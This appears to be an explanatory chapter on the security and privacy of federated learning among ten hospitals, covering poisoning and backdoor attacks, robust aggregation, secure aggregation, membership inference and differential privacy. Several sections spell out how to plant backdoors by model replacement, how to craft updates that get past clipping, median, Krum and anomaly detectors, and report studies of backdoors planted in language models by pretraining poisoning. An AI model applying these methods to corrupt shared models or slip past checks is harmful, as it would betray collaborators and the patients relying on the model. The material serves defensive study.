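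Google has used federated learning for years to improve Gboard, its phone keyboard, and has moved part of this work into trusted execution environments (TEEs). In 2025 it described a system that finds new words people type. Phones encrypt their data so that only published code running in a TEE can decrypt it, and that code releases only totals with added noise.

In healthcare, regulators may decide whether federated learning can be used. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the weights each provider sent might contain sensitive information and that the other participant might be able to reconstruct it, and the project went no further. The authority has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided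 that the participants assess the specific risks.

The Swedish model used tables of patient data, so the reassuring results for images don't show that the authority was wrong. The ten hospitals can expect similar questions about their own system. They should be able to say what kind of layer their model starts with, how many records and training steps go into each update, and who can see an update before it is added to the others.

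## Participants who send poisoned updates

One of the ten hospitals may try to corrupt the model. If the hospitals kept their scans in one archive, the others could search it for wrong labels. In federated learning they see only numbers computed from the scans. Secure aggregation hides even those numbers, and the server averages whatever it receives.

A dishonest hospital can poison its data or its update. In data poisoning, it changes scans or labels and then trains as agreed. In model poisoning, it alters the training software or the result, so it can send any numbers it likes. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a model step that returns the larger of two numbers. The gradient of this step is always 0 or 1, so no scan can make it 50, but altered software can report 50. The hospital's management doesn't have to be involved,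 since malware or one employee with access to the training machine is enough.

Checking labels doesn't catch all poisoned data. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe clean-label attacks, in which the attacker keeps the correct label and changes the image too slightly for anyone to notice. They consider these attacks impractical when participants' data differ a lot.

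A hospital can also lie about how many records it has. Federated averaging gives more influence to hospitals that report more records, so if nine of them have 300 records each and the tenth claims 27,000, the tenth supplies about 91 percent of the new model. The hospitals can prevent this by agreeing on fixed shares in advance.

### How one update can outweigh nine

Suppose all ten hospitals have equal influence. For one of the model's weights, nine honest hospitals send an update of 1 and the attacker sends −19. The sum is −10 and the mean is −1, so the weight moves by the amount the honest hospitals intended, but in the opposite direction. To produce any mean *t*, the attacker sends 10*t* minus the sum of the other updates, which here is 10·(−1) − 9 = −19.

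Model replacement does this for every weight at once. The attacker trains a model *X* that behaves as he wishes and tries to make it the next shared model. Near the end of training, the honest updates point in different directions and add up to roughly zero, so he doesn't need to know them. If the current model is *G*, he sends

10(*X* − *G*),

and averaging divides this by ten. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that this is an effective way to plant a backdoor. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise it from round to round and test whether the backdoor works.

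In one experiment, researchers taught an image classifier to label green cars as birds. The trigger for such a backdoor is something already in the scene, so nobody has to edit the image. In the hospitals' case, the trigger could be a particular implant that makes the classifier return "healthy". The experiment had 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. After one attacker had taken part in one round, the backdoor worked almost every time, and accuracy on other images did not change. Poisoning only the training data had no such effect in a single round. With repeated attacks, controlling 1 percent of participants was as effective as poisoning the data of 20 percent.

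Honest training gradually weakens a backdoor. In tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoors planted early disappeared quickly, while those planted near the end of training tended to last. Rare triggers also lasted longer than common ones, because honest participants had few examples that would correct them. The threat model of *CRFL* (2021), a defence against backdoors, therefore treats the model as infected in all later rounds, even if the attackers return to honest data.

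However, large updates are easy to notice. When *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) multiplied the attackers' weights by 5 and 10, the backdoor worked only slightly better and the model's accuracy fell. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic than sending unscaled poisoned updates over many rounds, although a lone attacker's backdoor may then fade. All ten hospitals take part in every round, so a dishonest one can keep its backdoor from fading by attacking each time.

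### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of unusual updates. Each rule works only if honest updates follow a certain pattern.

#### Norm clipping

The server measures the size of each update, usually as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and scales down any update above a limit. With a limit of 2, the attacker's −19 becomes −2 and the mean is (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7. The attacker still slows training but can't reverse it.

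To set the clipping limit, the hospitals need to know how large an honest update can be. A limit that is too low also shrinks the update of a hospital whose patients differ from the rest, but a limit high enough for that hospital lets an attacker send an update of the same size.

#### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. With nine updates of 1 and one of −19, the median is 1. The trimmed mean removes the *m* largest and *m* smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, so with *m* = 1 it also gives 1. Dishonest hospitals can't push the median beyond the range of the honest values if they make up fewer than half of all the hospitals.

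These rules are safe if the honest values lie close together. Suppose one weight helps to recognise a rare form of the disease. Two specialist hospitals send 5 for it and the other eight send 0, and all ten are honest. The mean is 1, but the median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that removes two values at each end. Under either rule, the model never learns the rare form from this weight.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw the effect in a model that predicts the next word a user types, where the median lowered accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 percent with no attacker present. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) describes bucketing as a partial remedy. The server first averages small random groups of updates, then applies the robust rule to the group averages, which lie closer together. But an attacker's update then spoils the average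 of its whole group.

#### Krum

Krum compares whole updates. For *n* participants, of whom up to *f* are attackers, it adds up the distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. It requires *n* to exceed 2*f* + 2, so with ten hospitals it tolerates at most three attackers.

Krum works if honest updates form the tightest cluster, but they often don't. Suppose three honest hospitals each change a different weight and send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Any two of these updates are about 1.41 apart. An update close to (0, 0, 0) is about 1 away from each of them, so Krum selects it. An attacker can hide a backdoor in such a small update. Krum then discards all the others, so the attacker doesn't have to scale his update up. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that when attackers made up a tiny fraction of 1,000 participants,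 Krum had a very high chance of selecting one of their updates.

Krum also publishes one participant's update as the next model, which exposes that hospital's data to the attacks in the previous section. Multi-Krum instead averages *c* selected updates, where *c* must satisfy *n* − *c* > 2*f* + 2. With ten hospitals and one suspected attacker, it can average at most five updates, so at least half the hospitals contribute nothing in that round.

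#### Trusted root data

In FLTrust, the server has a small, clean dataset and computes its own update on it in every round. The server weights each participant's update by the cosine of the angle between that update and its own, or by zero if the cosine is negative. It also scales each participant's update to the same length as the server's.

Suppose the server's update is (3, 4), which has length 5. If a hospital sends (6, 8), which points in the same direction, the server shortens it to (3, 4) and gives it a weight of 1. A hospital that sends (4, −3) gets a weight of 0, because its update is at a right angle to the server's. If that hospital treats patients who are missing from the server's dataset, the model loses what the hospital could have added. If an attacker sends (0, 50), the server shortens it to (0, 5) and gives it a weight of 0.8, because it points in roughly the same direction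 as the server's update.

FLTrust needs a clean root dataset that represents every hospital's patients. Collecting one raises the privacy problem that federated learning was meant to avoid, unless public scans are good enough.

#### Accuracy without an attack

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they divided unevenly among 1,000 participants.

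| Rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Trimmed mean and Multi-Krum caused little loss of accuracy here, but each participant had only about 50 images. Averages over many small datasets hide differences that would matter among ten large hospitals.

### Attacks designed for the rule

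Researchers first tested many of these rules against crude attacks, such as sending random numbers. An attacker who knows the rule can design a more effective attack, and Shejwalkar and colleagues describe how such attacks developed.

Little Is Enough shifts the average honest update by *z* standard deviations, calculated separately for each weight. If the honest values for a weight average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and *z* is 1, the attacker sends 1.5. Many honest hospitals send values that far from the average. The shift in each weight is small, but the attacker applies it to millions of weights at once.

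Later attacks use the server's rule to choose the size of the shift. The attacker estimates the average honest update from data he controls and picks a harmful direction. He then simulates the rule and looks for the largest step in that direction that still gets past it. A stronger version adapts the direction to the data instead of keeping it fixed. Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack trains the model to make more errors, then scales the resulting update to get past the rule.

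The same approach works for backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a term to the attacker's training objective that penalises anything the server's detector would flag as unusual. The resulting updates evaded even detectors that compare the direction of each update with the shared model.

### How many attackers does it take?

Many experiments assume that the attacker controls 20 to 50 percent of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling even 25 percent would mean controlling 250 million phones. They consider 0.1 percent realistic for poisoned data and 0.01 percent for altered updates. They studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy.

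With clipping, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, attackers at these shares lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, mainly because the server rarely selects an attacker. In one test, the server chose 50 of 34,000 participants per round. About three of the 34,000 were attackers, so only about one round in 200 would include one.

The results for plain averaging are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that it is "highly robust". For altered updates in the same test, the paper reports an accuracy loss of ten percentage points in its introduction but two in its results section. Its accuracy figures are also the highest the model reached in any round. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that one enormous update is enough to ruin a plain average, so these figures may describe the model before the damage. To get that accuracy back, an operator would have to notice the damage and return to an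 earlier version.

For collaborations between institutions, they argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make altered updates unrealistic. They therefore tested only poisoned data from a small share of the institutions' users, which had no effect even on a plain average. The ten hospitals can take this as evidence that a few mislabelled patients won't ruin their model. The tests don't cover a dishonest hospital, which would make up 10 percent of the participants and take part in every round. At that share, several of the attacks did visible damage, even against robust rules.

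#### Counting poisoned examples

Research on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays roughly the same however large the training set is. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 0.6 billion to 13 billion parameters. Models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

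The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. *SilentCall* (2026) trained a language model to make hidden calls to outside tools. In 161 runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up 49 percent of the data. The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which trigger harmful actions, worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts after the later stages of training when the poisoned share was 0.01 percent or less, although these runs were not repeated. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive safety training.

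General damage follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*,

where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. If *a* were 1.5, for example, reducing the share tenfold would reduce the damage about 32-fold. Diluting the poison with clean data therefore helps against general damage but may not help against a backdoor. This resolves much of the apparent conflict with Shejwalkar and colleagues, who measured general damage and acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best defences.

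None of these language models was trained with federated learning. In ordinary training, a poisoned example changes the model directly, whereas federated learning averages one hospital's update with nine others, which dilutes the poison and can defeat the attack. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used poisoned data alone to plant a pixel-pattern backdoor in a federated classifier, the backdoor worked no better than chance. So the hospitals can't conclude that 250 bad scans are enough to plant a backdoor in their model, or that 100 are harmless. But they shouldn't count on a large number of honest scans to protect them.

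### Secure aggregation hides bad updates

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates, so the server can't calculate their median. In the opening example it would receive only −10, the same sum as if all ten hospitals had sent −1. It therefore can't reject an attacker's update or find out later who sent it.

#### Proving that an update is within bounds

A hospital can prove in zero knowledge that its masked update is within an agreed size limit. It commits to the update, then proves that the committed numbers are small enough and that its masked message contains the same numbers.

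To prove that a secret number lies between 0 and 15, for example, the hospital commits to four bits. It shows that each bit *b* satisfies *b*(1 − *b*) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, and that the bits add up to the secret number when multiplied by 8, 4, 2 and 1. To limit the size of the update, it also proves that the sum of the squares of the update's entries is below a bound. The second proof isn't enough by itself because the arithmetic wraps around. The square of 45 is 2,025, which wraps to 5 modulo 101, so a large entry could pass as a small one.

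Four systems use this idea in different ways. The figures in the table are rough calculations from the designs, not measurements, and assume a model with 11 million weights. An unprotected update of this model takes about 44 megabytes.

| System | Who checks the proof | Main cost for each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Prio | Two or more servers that hold shares of the update | About 1.4 GB if it shares 16 separate bits per weight at 8 bytes each |
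| RoFL | One server | At least 352 MB, because it sends a 32-byte commitment for every weight |
| EIFFeL | The server and the other participants | About 400 MB, because it sends a share of its update to each of the nine others |
| ACORN | One server | Little extra traffic, but a slow public-key calculation for every weight |

In Prio, the updates stay secret if at least one server is honest, but the checks are reliable only if every server is. EIFFeL can check any condition that the hospitals can write as arithmetic, and it drops invalid updates without stopping the round. It works only if the number of malicious participants stays below a limit, because participants help with the checking. A few hundred megabytes per round is manageable for ten hospitals that train overnight, but would be too much for phones.

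#### Running the rule on hidden updates

The hospitals could also secret-share their updates between servers that apply a robust rule with MPC. The running time depends heavily on the rule, because comparisons are the slow step in MPC. With ten updates of 11 million weights each, clipping needs 110 million squarings but only ten comparisons. Krum measures the distances between 45 pairs of updates, which takes about 495 million squarings and relatively few comparisons. Sorting ten numbers takes 29 comparisons, so finding the median for every weight takes about 319 million, which makes the median the worst choice of the three for MPC. Clipping is the easiest to protect and, in tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, held up about as well as the more complicated rules.

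Aggregation code in a TEE can apply any of these rules at close to normal speed, but the hospitals have to accept the risk that the cloud operator breaks the hardware's protections.

A compromise that takes less computation is to use secure aggregation within small groups and compare the group averages. With five pairs of hospitals, the server can take the median of the five averages. But each hospital's update is then hidden only by its partner's, so the partner can work with the server to reveal it.

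### Why an update within bounds can carry a backdoor

Suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel's value in a scan by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the scan "diseased" if the sum is positive. One corner pixel is black in every ordinary scan, so its value is 0 and its weight has no effect on the sum.

1. The attacker sends −2 for the weight of this pixel and 0 for all others. The size of his update is 2, which is exactly the limit.
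2. The honest hospitals send 0 for this weight. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the pixel's value, so their scans give them no reason to change it.
3. Averaging moves the weight by −0.2 per round. After 20 rounds it has fallen by 4.
4. A diseased scan with a score of 3 still gets 3. If someone sets the corner pixel to 1, the score falls to −1 and the diagnosis becomes "healthy".

The hospital can give a valid proof of size in every round, and accuracy on ordinary scans does not change. A median would stop this attack because nine of the ten values are 0, but it would also erase a rare feature found only in one honest hospital's scans. The word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues had a similar weakness. Most of its weights belonged to individual words, and participants changed only the weights for words in their own data, so backdoors triggered by rare sentences survived.

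In deeper models, the attacker can train with the limit on update size as a constraint. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes an attacker who must keep his update below a size *M* and plans to multiply it by β. He trains the backdoor while keeping the update below *M*/β, so it stays below *M* after scaling.

Lowering the limit and adding noise make the attack harder. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried both together, as in differential privacy (see the next section). The backdoor still worked for some trigger sentences when 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round were attackers. Settings strict enough to stop it also made the model much less accurate. *CRFL* also certifies individual predictions against backdoors of limited strength, but in the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6 to 64.1 percent.

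### What monitoring can detect

A sudden drop in accuracy after a round is the clearest sign of a crude attack. If the server has access to individual updates, it may also detect one that is much larger than the rest or nearly identical to another. A slow attack on overall accuracy is harder to recognise. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an operator whose model reaches 80 percent accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85.

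Accuracy tests also miss backdoors, because the test scans don't contain the trigger, and they can miss the loss of a safety property. In *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023), one participant replaced a model trained to resist adversarial examples with an ordinary one. The new model remained accurate on normal inputs but was much easier to fool. The attacker needs an unprotected model for this, so the paper also examines how several participants could extract one from the protected model. The hospitals can detect this by attacking their own model after each round and recording how often the attacks succeed.

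Participants can help with testing, because each has scans that the others have never seen. *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2026) mentions an earlier defence in which randomly chosen participants test each new model on their private data and vote on whether something is wrong. Their tests can expose errors on a type of patient that only a few hospitals treat, but they miss a trigger that appears in none of the testers' data, and malicious participants can also be chosen to vote.

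Another useful test is to build the next model with and without one hospital's update and compare the two models' errors. With secure aggregation, the server must not receive both sums, since subtracting one from the other would reveal that hospital's update. The hospitals would have to run the comparison inside a TEE or with MPC.

If someone discovers a trigger, the hospitals can test it on saved versions of the model to find the round in which the backdoor first appeared, then resume training from an earlier version. To find out who planted it, they need signed commitments to every update and a contract that requires each hospital to open its commitments for an auditor. A backdoor built over 20 rounds may not stand out in any single update, so the auditor should add up each hospital's updates over many rounds.

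## Differential privacy and leaks from the finished model

Encryption and secure aggregation protect the hospitals' records only during training. Clinics can still query the finished model for traces of those records. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise during training, so that no single record has much effect on the weights.

### Was this patient in the training data?

The basic membership test treats a low error as a sign that a record was in the training data. It often wrongly flags easy records, since a clear, typical scan gets a low error even from a model that never trained on it. Stronger attacks correct for this with reference models, which are similar models the attacker trains, some with the patient's scan and some without. Suppose the models trained without the scan have an error of about 0.30 on it, and those trained with it have an error of about 0.10.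 If the hospitals' model has an error of 0.12, the patient was probably in the data. For an easy scan, both groups might have an error of 0.05, and the attacker learns nothing.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models so that they could run such an attack, called LiRA, on models with up to a billion weights. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When the models trained on each text once, as large models usually do, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. Training a small model with two passes over half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

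Earlier papers had reported about 0.8 for much simpler attacks. Many of those papers used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members, so an attack could succeed by recognising recent topics. In one test, classifiers with no access to the model beat the published attacks on such data.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this flaw with a randomised experiment. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they used a coin flip to choose which one to insert into the training data. The original model, which had trained on the same data without the insertions, served as an almost ideal reference.

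For documents seen once, the AUC was 0.767. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-members, the attack found only 3.8 percent of members, or 8.8 percent after a correction for how much the score varied within each document. Attacks without a reference model did little better than guessing. Two things made detection much easier:

- **Repetition.** Among scientific papers, the attack found 6 percent of those seen once, 41 percent of those seen four times and 79 percent of those seen eight times. There were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher levels, so these rates are rough.
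- **Short, formulaic text.** With a separate threshold for posts from the question site StackExchange, the attack found 52 percent of them after a single exposure.

Evidence also accumulates across documents. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, so a publisher with many articles can learn more than a patient with one record. The publisher needs comparable articles that were not in the training data, because training on some scientific papers also made others more predictable. That side effect was almost twice as large as the effect of membership itself.

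Much of the dispute over these attacks comes from mixing results for single documents with results for collections, and attacks that have good references with attacks that have none. The weak results for single documents give the hospitals little reassurance, because their classifier may train on the same few thousand scans dozens of times. That is closer to the repeated exposures than to a single pass through the internet.

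### Text that a model can recite

A language model that writes medical reports may reproduce passages from the reports it trained on, whereas a classifier that outputs only "healthy" or "diseased" can't reproduce a scan. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in 2025. In their best runs on the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8 percent of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Most attempts on other books recovered at most 10 percent. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that memorisation also varied by book in open models. The 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and 3.1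 appear to have memorised most of several books but little of many others.

A model can reproduce a text without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them word for word. It produced the next ten tokens for 7.54 percent of passages from its training data, and for 1.84 percent of passages written later. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore text the model could predict without having seen it. They recommend using comparable texts the model has never seen to set the threshold for claiming memorisation.

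A failed attack proves even less, because a model can store a text that a given prompt doesn't bring out. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily an attacker could extract a text and how easily he could detect that it was in the training data. If the hospitals test their model against one attack, they learn little about the others, so they need a limit that also holds for attacks nobody has invented yet.

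### The definition

Take two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and a training procedure *M* that uses randomness. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for all such pairs and every set *S* of possible results

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

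Let *S* be the set of all models that classify a certain scan as "diseased" with more than 99 percent confidence. If training without Mr. Miller's record has a 1 percent probability of producing such a model, then at ε = 1 training with his record has a probability of at most 2.7 percent plus δ of producing one.

The number δ allows for rare failures and must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. For example, a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record out of 30,000 always exposes somebody, yet it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/30,000.

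The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows and however much computing power they have. It also covers everything anyone later computes from the model. A clinic can ask a million questions, or steal the weights, without weakening it. But the guarantee does weaken each time the hospitals train another model on the same records and release it. Two releases with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of up to 2.

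### DP-SGD

The standard way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. Each step works as follows.

1. The program picks a random batch, in which every record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record. Ordinary training needs only the batch's total, so this step takes extra time or memory.
3. It shortens every gradient longer than a limit *C* to length *C*. This is norm clipping, as in the previous section, but for single records instead of whole updates.
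4. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise to every entry. The noise has a standard deviation of σ*C*, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. It divides by the expected batch size and updates the weights.

Suppose *C* is 1 and three scans have the gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0) and (0, −0.5). The first has length 5, so clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8). The sum is then (1.2, 0.3). If the noise is (0.4, −0.7), the noisy sum is (1.6, −0.4), which the program divides by 3. Leaving out any one scan would change the sum by at most 1, and noise of about that size makes the difference hard to see.

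#### Accounting

An observer learns a little from every training step, and a program called an accountant calculates the total from σ, the number of steps and the share of records in each batch. Adding up the epsilons overestimates this total. For 2,000 steps with ε = 0.05 each, the sum is 100, but a classic theorem gives about 16 with δ = 10⁻⁵, because the random privacy losses partly cancel. Modern accountants calculate the total numerically and get close to the true value. They also factor in the attacker's uncertainty about which batches contained a record, which is valid only if the batches are drawn at random. Ordinary training shuffles the data and goes through them in order, which requires a different calculation.

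#### Why it needs large batches

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD. Training ran for 100,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and about 518,000 text sequences per batch, and gave a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The noise added to *d* weights has a length of about σ*C*√*d*. For VaultGemma this is roughly 19,000*C*, while the clipped gradients could add up to 518,000*C*. If the hospitals train 11 million weights with σ = 1 and batches of 300 scans, the noise has a length of about 3,300*C* and the gradients add up to at most 300*C*. Training can still make progress, because the noise points in a new direction at each step and partly averages out, but it will be slow and inaccurate.

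The hospitals can improve this ratio by starting with a public image model and training only a last layer. With 768 inputs and two classes, that layer has about 1,500 weights, and the noise has a length of about 39*C*. The guarantee then covers only the hospitals' records, not the images used to train the public model.

### Epsilon as a limit on attacks

Let *S* be the set of models for which an attacker says "this patient was in the data". The definition then becomes

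true positive rate ≤ *e*^ε · false positive rate + δ.

The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that differential privacy is equivalent to a set of limits on false alarms and missed detections. Swapping the two datasets gives another limit, which is tighter when ε is large. The table ignores δ, and its last column applies if the patient had an even chance of being in the data.

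| ε | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 1% false positives | Best possible share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 55% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who tolerates very few false positives can identify almost none of the people whose data trained the model. At ε = 8, the guarantee puts almost no limit on how many the attacker could identify.

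A single pair of ε and δ can greatly understate how well DP-SGD protects training data. For one published image classifier, a pair with ε of about 7.5 gives an upper limit of 99.95 percent on the share of members an attacker can find at a 10 percent false-positive rate. The full calculation for the same training run lowers that limit to 61 percent. Gomez and colleagues, who made this comparison, propose reporting a single number, μ, instead. It means that spotting a member is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a number came from, when both have standard deviation 1 and their centres are μ apart. For this classifier μ is about 1.56, which limits the attacker to about 6 percent of members at a 0.1 percent false-positive rate.

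Epsilons with different deltas are not comparable either. A model with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so a buyer should ask for μ or the full curve of ε against δ.

### Why large epsilons stop known attacks

In tests, models with ε = 8 or more have resisted the best membership attacks. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to real attackers' limited knowledge of the dataset. Differential privacy protects a patient even in the worst possible dataset and against someone who has every other record. A real attacker may know only that the hospitals drew their patients from a certain region. This uncertainty about the other records acts as additional noise.

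Lowy and colleagues calculated that, for one standard mechanism and some populations, ε = 7.5 protects against such an attacker as well as ε = 0.1 does against the worst case, so the attacker could guess correctly at most 52.5 percent of the time. The benefit shrank when the data contained outliers, such as a patient with a very unusual scan, who may have the most to lose.

*Stolen Memories* (2019) attacked models trained with several values of epsilon and concluded that the benefits of large ones "cannot be taken for granted". *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports that an attack using poisoned training data extracted a social security number from a small language model even after DP-SGD. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since DP-SGD with very little noise has an enormous epsilon, but it shows that using DP-SGD doesn't by itself guarantee protection.

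With ε = 1, the hospitals can promise patients that no attack will reveal more than the limits in the table. With ε = 8, they can quote the limits from the full curve and list the attacks that failed in their own tests. They would have to repeat those tests as attacks improve, and they shouldn't call the model "provably private" based on epsilon alone.

### Who adds the noise

In central differential privacy, the server collects the data or the updates and adds noise. Staab and colleagues point out that this protects only against people who get hold of the finished model, and assumes that everyone who handled the data earlier can be trusted. In local differential privacy, the participants add noise before they send anything, so they don't have to trust the server.

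Local noise is larger because every participant has to hide its data alone. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 10 in the sum is enough. A trusted server adds that noise once. If each of ten hospitals adds it instead, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10·√10, or about 32. If each of 30,000 patients added it, the noise would be about 173 times as large as with a trusted server.

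Distributed noise avoids most of this loss of accuracy. Each hospital adds noise of 10/√10, or about 3.2, and secure aggregation shows the server only the sum, which contains noise of 10.

| | Central | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server sees | Every update without noise | Every update with full noise | Only the sum |
| Noise in the sum of ten updates | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| What the hospitals must trust | The server's honesty and security | Their own software | Secure aggregation, and enough other hospitals to add their share |

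If three hospitals skip their noise, or tell the server what they added, the sum is hidden only by the other seven hospitals' noise, which totals 8.4. The hospitals can plan for this by adding 3.8 each, which raises the total to 12 if everyone is honest. Ten hospitals can easily tolerate the extra noise, so distributed noise suits them best. Central noise inside a TEE is an alternative if they trust the hardware.

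### What it costs in accuracy

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had VaultGemma and other models write encyclopedia articles and counted how many of their statements the real articles supported. The last two rows of the table come from these tests, and the others come from Sinha and colleagues.

| Test | VaultGemma, ε ≤ 2 | Gemma 3 1B, no privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
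|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Supported statements, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Supported statements, articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. Not all of the difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from the noise, since Gemma 3 is also a newer design. Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many weights, scored 50.3 percent on the science articles. But Sinha and colleagues detected no memorised passages in VaultGemma when they tested about a million samples, while every other Gemma model had some.

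Adding privacy only in fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller dataset, did less damage. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with six billion weights on new articles about AI. The share of its statements that were supported fell from 37.7 percent without privacy to 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9 percent before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had gained nothing measurable from the new articles but had kept most of what it learned before.

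When the private models failed to learn a fact, they often stated something false instead. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads a model's predictions over more words, including wrong ones. In an artificial test, GPT-2 learned none of the made-up facts at ε ≤ 13, even after 900 repetitions.

These results are for language models, and a classifier with two possible answers has far less to learn. The hospitals should still expect accuracy to fall most for patients with rare forms of the disease, because clipping limits each patient's influence and the noise can obscure a handful of clipped gradients. They should measure accuracy for those patients separately, since an average across all patients would hide the drop.

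### One record or one person?

An epsilon means little unless we know its unit, which is the amount of data by which *D* and *D*′ may differ. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 therefore doesn't apply to a person who appears on many web pages.

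Applying the definition *k* times in a row, changing one record each time, gives the guarantee for a group of *k* records:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^(*k*ε) · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ(*e*^(*k*ε) − 1)/(*e*^ε − 1).

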